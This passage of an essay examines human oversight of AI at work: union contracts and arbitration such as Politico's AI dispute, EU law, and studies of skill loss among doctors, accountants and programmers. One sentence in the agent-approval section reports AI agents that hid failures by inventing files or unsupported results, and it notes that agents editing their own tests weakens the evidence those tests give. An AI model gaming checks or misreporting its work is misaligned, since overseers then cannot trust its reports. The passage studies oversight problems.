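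The unions had been right to warn about inexperienced drivers, but they had been slower to object to the older danger to track workers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Decision Adopting General Order 175 for Roadway Worker Protections* (2013) records that when the state began considering new rules for track workers in 2009, the transit agencies and their unions generally replied that existing protections were adequate if people followed them. After the 2008 death, a joint committee of BART managers and union representatives had reviewed devices to warn track workers of approaching trains and decided none was ready. Simple approval had worked thousands of times a year for people who knew the line, which made it easy to mistake their skill for the safety of the procedure.

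BART carried no passengers during the strike and ran so few trains that a short period without accidents would have been almost no evidence that the trainees were ready, although BART could also say that the operation mostly ran safely. The FAA had reduced the load on its remaining controllers in 1981, whereas BART ran fewer trains but let an inexperienced operator approach people on the track at full speed.

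BART suspended simple approval the day after the deaths, abolished it later that month, and began slowing trains to 27 miles an hour near track workers. The Federal Transit Administration's *Rail Transit Roadway Worker Protection* (2024) barred agencies across the country from relying on workers' ability to spot a train as their only protection. It also required agencies to assess the risks of track work and set redundant protections for each category of work.

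## Union contracts and AI since 2023: the right to review and refuse

The controllers' strike and the BART strike took skilled operators away from systems that depended on them. Since 2023, several unions have tried to keep such people in place by contract. Their clauses require an employer to give notice of a new AI system, have a person check its output, or leave a person at the controls. These measures are all called human oversight, but they differ widely in who has to be present, what they can see and what they may stop. One of the first clauses to reach an arbitrator came from a contract at Politico, an American company that covers politics and policy.

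### Two AI products at Politico

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021. In 2024 they ratified their first contract, which took 20 months to negotiate and runs for three years, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice, and bargain in good faith, before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a release from NewsGuild, the parent union. It also required any AI the company used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

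In August 2024, Politico put AI-written live summaries of the Democratic National Convention at the top of its home page, and it did the same for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The A.V. Club's *Politico staff gear up for legal battle with management over AI* reports that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and credited Kamala Harris with things Joe Biden had done. In March 2025, Politico launched Report Builder, a tool made with the firm Capitol AI. It wrote policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers and cited journalists' articles as sources. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) alleges that the tool described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law, and made up lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

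Management's defence was mostly about definitions. In *AI in Court*, an article for a socialist publication, workers told Reiber (2025) that managers had called the summaries "just transcripts" and said they could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not transcribe. Managers also said that the journalists' contract did not cover tools built by the technology and business departments. According to a press-feed item by TokenRing (2025), management also argued that the summaries were not "newsgathering". Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, a hostile article, reports a deputy editor's claim that journalists' ethical standards did not apply to the output because programmers had created the tool.

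Part of Politico's argument was a fair reading of the contract. The oversight clause covered only newsgathering, and a program that condenses a televised speech does not call sources. But if the arbitrator had accepted the argument about departments, Politico could have avoided human review of any article by having its engineers publish it.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given no notice of either product, had not bargained over them, and had published their output without human editing. He wrote that AI, as the company had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The union chose which findings to publicise, but Politico did not dispute them in public. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff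 that they respected the decision and that the company had to "adapt quickly". In May 2026, after months of talks over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and never to bring back the live summaries. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* called the agreement a "final victory".

### What the award enforced

Politico had plenty of people who could have checked the summaries, but it assigned none of them to do it. It also published the summaries outside its normal content system, so editors could not see them before readers did. The union says managers then removed errors without publishing the usual corrections, which would make it hard to learn how often the tool went wrong.

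Somebody at Politico clearly had the authority to take an AI summary down. According to the union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, withdrawing a human reporter's article requires approval from the newsroom's leaders, but the AI summaries disappeared without it. The award enforced the union's right to advance notice of a tool and to bargain over it, and the company's duty to have a person review the output. It did not give individual journalists a right to stop a bad summary.

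That kind of authority is slow. The award came 15 months after the union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the shutdown came about 21 months after that filing. Report Builder started during the dispute and apparently stayed on sale for about 14 months. The contract was effective against the two products, but the union could not have used it to catch any particular error, because a false sentence on a home page needs correcting within minutes.

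The arbitrator had no reason to ask how well reviewers would catch errors. Politico's journalists caught the error of treating Roe v. Wade as current law, as almost anyone who covers American politics would. A wrong but plausible date is harder to catch, especially in the fortieth report of the day. The contract does not appear to specify how long reviewers should spend on a report or what they should know about its subject. Researchers have since measured reviewers' skill in other professions.

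The remedy removed the tools, so nobody needed to be trained to check them. This helps oversight in one way, because the journalists keep practising the reporting and editing skills a reviewer would need, much as the SAS mechanics in Sweden kept making their own diagnoses. It does not determine how many journalists there will be. The union reported over 270 members in 2025 and over 225 in 2026, and its releases do not explain the fall. The three-year contract also has to be renegotiated in 2027, when Politico may well ask for more freedom to use AI.

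### The right to take one's name off

At other newspapers the argument has been about bylines. McClatchy, which owns the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*, uses a "content scaling agent" built on Anthropic's Claude model to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. Several of its unions have filed grievances, saying the company did not give the notice their contracts require for major technological changes. *Fighting the Machine* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) found that the label on such a story depends on the union. A non-union paper in Pennsylvania prints "Reporting by" before the reporter's name and adds a note about AI assistance. At the *Bee*, whose union ratified a contract with AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names and the story carries an editor's name instead.

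A reporter who withholds a byline refuses responsibility for the text, which is reasonable if nobody asked the reporter to check it. The story still runs, and the reporter, who knows the subject best, may have less reason to correct it unless the editor asks. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* also worried that refusing would reduce their page views, which their managers track, so using the right to refuse may put reporters at a disadvantage at work.

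McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that a company negotiator told the *Bee*'s union the tool was meant to give reporters more time for original work. If it does, reporters would keep practising the skill that matters most for catching errors, but someone would still have to spend part of that time reading the tool's output.

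### An operator for every crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract clause that deals with machine controls. They struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay, and settled the automation dispute in January 2025. The *Master Contract* between USMX, the port employers' alliance, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". That definition alone is a weak test, because a person who presses a start button has interacted with the machine.

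The rules on cranes are stricter. Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to load or unload ships. They may use them in the container yard, but any installed under the new contract must give a union operator "control of the vertical and horizontal movement of cargoes". When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it must have at least one operator for each of these cranes. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number of operators.

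This clause is rare among recent AI and automation clauses because it makes the operator do the work, not just watch it. Operators who place containers all day keep the skill they would need if an automatic function failed, which was Bainbridge's reason for recommending hands-on control. They work from video, so the contract also covers the information they receive. According to an appendix, skilled people can place containers with gaps of only two inches if they have cameras, position sensors and systems that damp the swing of the load. The employers and the union agreed to look for more technology of this kind. As it improves, the operator's control could become a formality without anyone breaking the contract.

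The older yard cranes are exempt and keep their existing staffing. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, such cranes make part of each movement automatically, and a worker lifts and places containers remotely by video, sometimes for several cranes in turn. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the contract was public, predicted that the deal would add one job per semi-automated crane, but in New Jersey these were to be maintenance jobs. Maintenance workers may be useful when a crane breaks down, but they do not relieve an operator who is watching too many screens.

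The union can also ask for an independent audit of any new technology. A terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the dockworkers may stop work. Politico's journalists had no comparable penalty in the terms their union has described, which may be one reason the remedy there took six months.

### Scripts and hospital wards

The Writers Guild of America struck the Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, nothing an AI system produced counted as literary material, so a studio could not use AI output to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio could not require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them when material it gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract expired in May 2026, and its successor kept these rules.

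The duty to disclose gives writers information, and the right to decline lets them stay in practice by writing drafts themselves, though neither was designed for oversight. These terms protect writers who get the job, but a studio can still order fewer scripts or hire fewer junior writers. The Guild partly addressed this in a separate 2023 clause that set a minimum number of writers for many television series. That clause may do more to train new writers than the rules on AI.

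Nurses' unions want nurses to have the right to overrule an algorithm at the bedside. Many American hospitals use software to score how much care each patient needs, and the score can affect how many nurses are on the ward. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed about 2,300 nurses in 2024. Of those whose employers used such scores, more than two-thirds said the scores did not match their own assessments. The survey shows that the question of who decides comes up often, although the respondents were not a random sample and a mismatch does not show who was right. Nurses in New York City won contract language on AI when they ended a large strike in early 2026.

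A right to overrule the score would give nurses authority when the decision is made, which the Politico contract did not give anyone. Nurses also see the patient, so they have information that the software lacks. But understaffing would weaken this right. A nurse with too many patients has little time to dispute a score, and if the score has already determined how many nurses are on the shift, overruling it mid-shift will not bring in another.

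### "It's just too soon"

Employers rarely object in public to human oversight. The *New York Times* already forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review. But in April 2026 its managers deleted or altered most of the union's proposals on AI, including one that would have put such a rule in the contract. They told CJR that evolving technology requires flexibility. At ProPublica, where journalists struck for a day that month partly over AI, the executive Tyson Evans said it was "just too soon" to make commitments in a contract that lasts several years. Phan Nay (2026) reports in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* that unions in British Columbia hear the same from employers in several industries. The unions reply that the province's film and theatre technicians have had AI terms for years.

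The history of the railways partly supports the employers, since the 1937 promise to put firemen on diesel locomotives cost little at first but took almost fifty years to undo. A clause that requires a person to read every AI-written sentence could look as odd in ten years. But an employer can change its own policy at any time, including when the policy becomes expensive, and a worker who objects has nobody outside the company to appeal to. A three-year contract seems a reasonable compromise, since both sides can revise it before the technology has changed too much.

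Delay is a more concrete drawback. A port employer has to notify the union before it buys new technology, and the two sides have 120 days to agree locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to decide. These limits add up to 210 days, plus the hearing itself. The employers say they need new equipment because most ports have no spare land. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) gives the example of a terminal that had room for 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes.

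Other employers have insisted on their right to manage. A memorandum at Harvard lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns at a committee, and the university will bargain over the effects on working conditions only as far as federal law already requires. In return, the union withdrew its own proposals. A second memorandum, from Harvard (2026), has almost the same wording. Neither passage gives anyone a right to review what the AI does.

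The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked an arbitration board for a clause requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The case covered 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. Unlike the Politico arbitrator, who interpreted a contract that both sides had already signed, the board was setting the terms of a new one. It refused the clause on 17 August 2026. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) explains that the board saw no need for the clause because the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

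The hospitals won, but on grounds that could help the union later, since a hospital will now find it hard to argue that AI is not a technological change. The union did not get the earlier warning it wanted. Staff might use a program to draft notes for months before anyone could say it had changed a job, and by then the hospital would have less reason to reconsider. The Canadian Union of Public Employees had already told its branches that no single AI clause would protect them, and that they should build protections across the whole agreement over several rounds of bargaining.

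### Yale's empty desks

Most of these clauses apply when an employer introduces something, but they are much less use when it leaves a vacancy unfilled. Local 34 of UNITE HERE, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, calls this "passive automation". Yale committed $150 million to AI over five years and in late 2024 released Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several companies' models. Deminne (2026) reports in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* that the union's membership had grown for years and reached 4,112 in April 2025, then dropped sharply. One member said she was doing work that three people used to do.

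A 2022 agreement requires Yale to give 90 days' notice of technology that could substantially alter union members' work. The union says Yale gave none, and has filed a grievance. Yale says using AI is voluntary. Workers reply that managers press them to use it and that job advertisements now ask for AI skills. If Yale is right that nobody has to use Clarity, the union may struggle to show which day the technology was introduced.

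The union's figures do not show how many jobs AI eliminated. Yale also paused hiring in 2025 to prepare for a higher federal tax on its endowment, so some posts may have stayed empty for financial reasons. For oversight, the cause of the job losses matters less than whether the remaining staff can review AI's work. Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, used to spend weeks writing and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now have AI write them, and she moves equipment and sets up rooms. She could still tell a good appeal from a bad one, but Yale no longer has her read them, and she may get worse at it after a few years of logistics work.

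The University of Toronto came close to a strike over the same problem in the autumn of 2026. It had planned to save $20 million by not replacing people who left. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the settlement, which covers more than 6,100 staff, strengthened job protection and added a letter of intent on AI. The university recognised the need for human judgement in reviewing employment decisions, and agreed to offer training and to monitor AI's effects on administrative work. The letter is weaker than a ban or a staffing rule, but monitoring would at least give the union figures, which Local 201 lacked when GE closed the Pilot Program at Lynn.

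New York's printers got a job guarantee in return for accepting attrition, but Yale's clerical workers say attrition is happening to them without an agreement. To prevent it, a contract would have to set how many people must do a task, as the dock contract does for cranes. That is much harder to write for an office, where staffing isn't tied to a particular machine that needs an operator.

### What the law adds

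Contracts protect only the workers they cover, who are a small share of the American workforce. The dock agreement covers 24,000 people at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The Writers Guild's covers about 11,500, and Politico's fewer than 300. Together, these three contracts cover about one American worker in 4,500. Contracts for actors, nurses and other journalists cover many more, but only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union. Among journalists, the share was about one in six in 2022, according to a survey cited by CJR. The NewsGuild represents 27,000 journalists, and many of their contracts have no AI clause yet.

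A union without such a clause must rely on the general duty to bargain. In the United States, employers generally have to bargain over what a new system does to jobs, and sometimes over the decision to install it, so Reiber oversimplifies in writing that workplace technology is not a mandatory subject of bargaining. Some public employers have a wider exemption. Washington State's civil service law lists "the use of technology" among the matters the state does not bargain over, and House Bill 1622 was introduced in 2025 to make the state's public employers bargain over AI that affects pay or working conditions. A union that gains the right to bargain must still win concessions, as Norway's unions found after 1977.

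A law can require a human driver without contract negotiations. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying in 2023 that the state's existing regulators were enough. Kentucky's milder 2024 law required a human in the heaviest automated trucks only until the end of July 2026.

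A rule of this kind guarantees staffing, but its other effects depend on the worker's duties. In 2025 the company Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas, then put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Aurora said the observer would not drive and the computer would still handle everything, including pulling over in an emergency. The observer met one of the four conditions and probably had the skill for a second, but had no authority to use that skill.

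German works councils have stronger rights than most American unions, but their strongest right is meant to limit monitoring. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court held that a works council could not block a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. An employer can therefore introduce a tool that slowly weakens employees' skills without needing the council's agreement under this rule, if the tool does not record what they do.

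The European Union's AI Act has rules closer to the issue in the Politico dispute. Since August 2026, publishers have had to label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This encourages publishers to review the text, but they may label it instead. A European site could legally have run Politico's unedited summaries, errors included, as long as it said that AI had written them.

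The Act requires much more of high-risk systems, which include those used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its output, disregard that output and stop the system. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

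On paper, this covers skill, information and authority better than any of the union contracts, and for far more people. It requires that someone do the job, but it doesn't specify how many overseers there should be, how much time they should have, or how and how often an employer should test their competence.

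## Skill loss among people who supervise AI, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act will require employers to assign oversight to competent people, and some union contracts already require a person to review what an AI system produces. These rules are of little use if reviewers lose their skill while the system does the work. Since 2021 researchers have begun to measure whether this happens, first among doctors and later among programmers and students. Most have tested handover, which Gaube and colleagues define as taking over when a system fails. Fewer have tested error detection, or noticing a bad result while the system is running and deciding whether to override it.

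### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious, but the endoscopist decides whether to act on the box and so keeps full authority over the software.

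Four Polish clinics installed AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the examination date determined whether the software was switched on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the clinics' records to compare 795 examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been doctors for 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before installation and 22.4 percent after. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

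The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so another change at the same time may explain the result. The later patients were younger, which should lower the adenoma detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. A change in the clinics' work is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even though Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 at each clinic after the software arrived. The extra patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

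The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men. The men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The clinics that started with the highest rates lost the most, but if luck had contributed to those high rates, they would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

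If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the software's box. Forgetting is a less likely reason, since they still did 47 percent of their examinations without the software, and people with decades of experience do not forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the picture when AI was helping, though it does not show that the habit continued once the software was off. Retraining would do little for a doctor who still has the skill but has stopped searching as hard.

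With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before the clinics had AI. The difference from the pre-AI rate was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, if using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, a trial that compares their results with and without the software will make it look more useful than it is.

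### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations and found neither lasting learning nor lasting loss of skill. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, but this time the measure was how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced endoscopists did so in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors in this group who had found the fewest growths at the start did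 very few of the final examinations, which raised the group's average.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, so any lapse of attention it caused could have worn off, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the estimated odds of a find after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower bound, a starting rate of 28.3 percent would fall to about 23 percent. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two intervals overlap.

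A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because the doctors kept using AI throughout. Okumura and colleagues (2025) reported in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* on a centre that put AI detection software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. But this was a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. Ordinary improvement over three years could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

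The findings from the Polish clinics are therefore a warning that later studies have not confirmed. Budzyń and colleagues seem right to have called their study "hypothesis-generating" when they replied to letters about it, including one with the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Accountants who could no longer do the accounts

An accounting firm in northern Europe lost a skill much more thoroughly, and noticed only when it gave up the software. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) use the pseudonym AccComp for the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of energy companies and other clients. Its accountants calculated how much value clients' buildings, machines and vehicles had lost each year. The country's accounting and tax rules gave different answers, and a difference left to build up for several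 years was hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program that made these calculations and produced reports in the format of the tax forms. The accountants found it faultless. One recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". After seven years the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. The accountants then discovered they had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients. They had to relearn the job while doing it, partly by checking the tax figures in spreadsheets.

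AccComp had provided staffing, information and authority for oversight, and had made some effort to preserve skill. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports and were supposed to check them. The program could show the logic behind its calculations, its supplier offered training, and AccComp appointed one accountant to keep the others up to date with the rules. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and they sent reports to the tax office without examining them. One, who remembered tuning out during the training, said, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself."

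An accountant with 15 years at the firm had forgotten how to do the work, which is skill decay. Two colleagues who joined the department at about the time the program arrived had never learned the finer points, because the program handled the difficult cases they would have learned from. Refresher training might restore the first accountant's skill fairly quickly, but the other two would partly be learning the job for the first time.

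The evidence comes from one firm and consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, who mostly recalled past events. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. The researchers discovered the skill loss by accident while studying something else, and a firm that never drops its software may never discover the same problem. The program applied fixed rules and was almost always right. Users of an AI system that makes visible mistakes may stay more alert.

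According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), AccComp's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. He may well be right about the benefit, since the firm saved time for seven years and then had one painful changeover. But the firm chose when to drop the program. If the program had failed just before a tax deadline, the accountants would have had no time to relearn the work.

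### Learning with an assistant

The accountants who never learned the finer points are more worrying in the long run, because they would have replaced the experienced staff. Experiments can test this kind of loss more cleanly than the clinics' records could, since researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did so with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that those with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a later test taken without it, and had not finished the work significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the lowest scores came from developers who had delegated the work to the AI. They chose to delegate, however, so they may already have differed from the others.

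*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI users took an average of 5.9 minutes on one task, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the AI users could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the others. By the later test, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. Forgetting a line does little harm in itself, because a programmer can look it up, but the AI users also did worse on the retention quiz as a whole, which suggests that they had understood less of what they handed in.

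Two experiments outside programming also linked AI use to worse unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an assistant that would give them the answer. Those who had used it did worse without it and gave up more easily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. But the AI users' earlier scores overstated how well they would do alone, and a manager who sees only finished work would be misled in the same way.

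Other trials found no harm, or a clear benefit. In one that Fan describes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy, and the AI commented on their attempts instead of writing responses for them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

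A trial with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils provides the most useful comparison because it tested two versions of the same AI tutor. An unrestricted version raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their marks in a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints and withheld solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and did no detectable harm to exam marks. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 54 people learning about algorithms. They learned most from an assistant that withheld full solutions and gave them a workbench for running their own code. However, the assistant's makers ran this trial, and some groups had as few as seven members.

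Fan concludes that what a person learns seems to depend on how much of the thinking they do. The trials do not prove this, because researchers cannot control how much someone thinks while using an assigned interface. Most participants were also beginners, so the results are more relevant to a workplace's future overseers than to its current ones.

### Approving the work of an agent

An AI agent produces plans, commands, file changes and messages, often faster than anyone can read them, whereas the endoscopist looks at one picture at a time and the accountant had one report to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the old problems of supervision worse. The person overseeing an agent usually also wants its work finished, and so has a reason to approve what it does.

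Many AI agents ask for permission before certain steps. When most of the steps are harmless, people get used to approving them and stop reading closely, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call approval fatigue. Asking less often would reduce the fatigue, but the overseer would then know less about what the agent had been doing when it asked. Relying on the agent's own summary is also risky, because in some tests agents have hidden their failures by making up files or reporting results they had no evidence for.

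Even a modest amount of AI output can be too much to check item by item. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Programmers face much larger volumes. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how Claude translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is 535,000 / 11, or roughly 49,000 lines a day. Assume that a careful reviewer can read 400 lines of unfamiliar code an hour and can keep this up for six hours a day:

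- one reviewer reads 400 × 6 = 2,400 lines a day;
- keeping up with the agent takes 49,000 / 2,400, or about 20 reviewers;
- one reviewer working alone needs 535,000 / 2,400, or about 223 working days.

The Rust version may have had a different number of lines, and some people read faster. But even a reviewer ten times as fast would have seen only about half of each day's code.

Reading a sample does not help much unless the reviewer knows where to look. A reviewer who reads 2,400 of 49,000 lines sees about 5 percent of them. If the day's work contains ten serious errors in random places, even a reviewer who recognises every error on sight has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten. An experienced engineer would do better by reading the parts most likely to be wrong. Sumner had created Bun, so he knew the old program well. Someone who had only ever supervised agents would have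 had less knowledge to guide their reading.

No single engineer could have read all of this code in 11 days, so a port on this scale has to rely on automated tests. Tests suit a translation unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. An engineer can run both on the same inputs thousands of times and compare the results. The Rust compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error before a program runs. But tests cannot reveal a fault on inputs nobody tried, and tests based on the old program will pass code that copies its mistakes. If the agent is allowed to edit the tests, passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it had passed its tests.

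There is still little evidence on how often AI agents cause people to lose skills at work. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what might go wrong when agents take on specific job tasks. Loss of capability made up 21.3 percent of the risk scenarios they analysed. Workers found the scenarios plausible, but the figure measures how often the model generated this risk, not how often it occurs.

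### Practice, drills and junior posts

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The endoscopy studies come closest to testing the first idea. Detection did not fall in Japan, where the software was in half of the rooms, but it did fall in Poland, even though the software was off for nearly half of the examinations. Regular unaided work may therefore be enough to preserve skill, but an employer cannot assume so. Separate records would at least help hospitals notice a decline. AccComp could have done something similar by asking each accountant to prepare one client's figures by hand every year and compare them with the program's.

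Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task, though they offer no trial to support this. Rotation gives people a rest from monitoring and some practice, but it requires somebody to keep doing the task unaided. An endoscopy clinic can easily arrange that, but few companies would have engineers translate half a program by hand to keep them in practice.

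An employer can test error detection more directly by planting known mistakes in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. These drills have to continue until the reviewer has seen many planted errors, because a small sample gives an imprecise result. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 scores 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. Drills are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge. American air traffic controllers did not report errors when doing so led to discipline, and reviewers who expect punishment for a low score will probably try to evade the test. A union could agree to planted errors on condition that a poor result leads to training. None of the studies of doctors, accountants and programmers described here compares union with non-union workplaces, so they cannot show whether such an agreement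 would preserve more skill than an employer's own policy.

Protecting junior posts preserves a supply of future overseers only if juniors learn the work. The learning experiments suggest that juniors should attempt a task before they see the AI's version, and that they will learn less if they spend the day approving finished output. They may still be able to use AI without losing skill. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more growths with the software and did no worse after they stopped using it. Learning without AI may not slow work much either, since Shen and Tamkin's developers were not significantly faster with it. Fan cites early signs that firms adopting AI are hiring fewer juniors. If that continues, firms may have too few juniors for any training method to make much difference.

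The evidence for redesigning the interface is better, although it comes from teaching, not from oversight at work. The tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by the one that gave answers. AccComp's program only offered explanations, which the accountants ignored, but an interface can require more, such as having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Making people think harder does not always help, however. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those told what to fix by the AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as those only prompted to reflect. People also tend to dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Reviewers could not record a decision for every step an agent takes, so an employer would have to reserve this requirement for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

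### When an automated check is better

All these remedies take time, and for some tasks the time would be wasted. Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers can introduce mistakes and biases of their own. Suppose an automated check leaves 5 wrong results among 10,000. A reviewer then corrects 2 of the 5, but also wrongly changes 1 in every 1,000 of the good results. The review removes 2 errors and adds about 10. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

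*c* × *e* > *a* × (1 − *e*),

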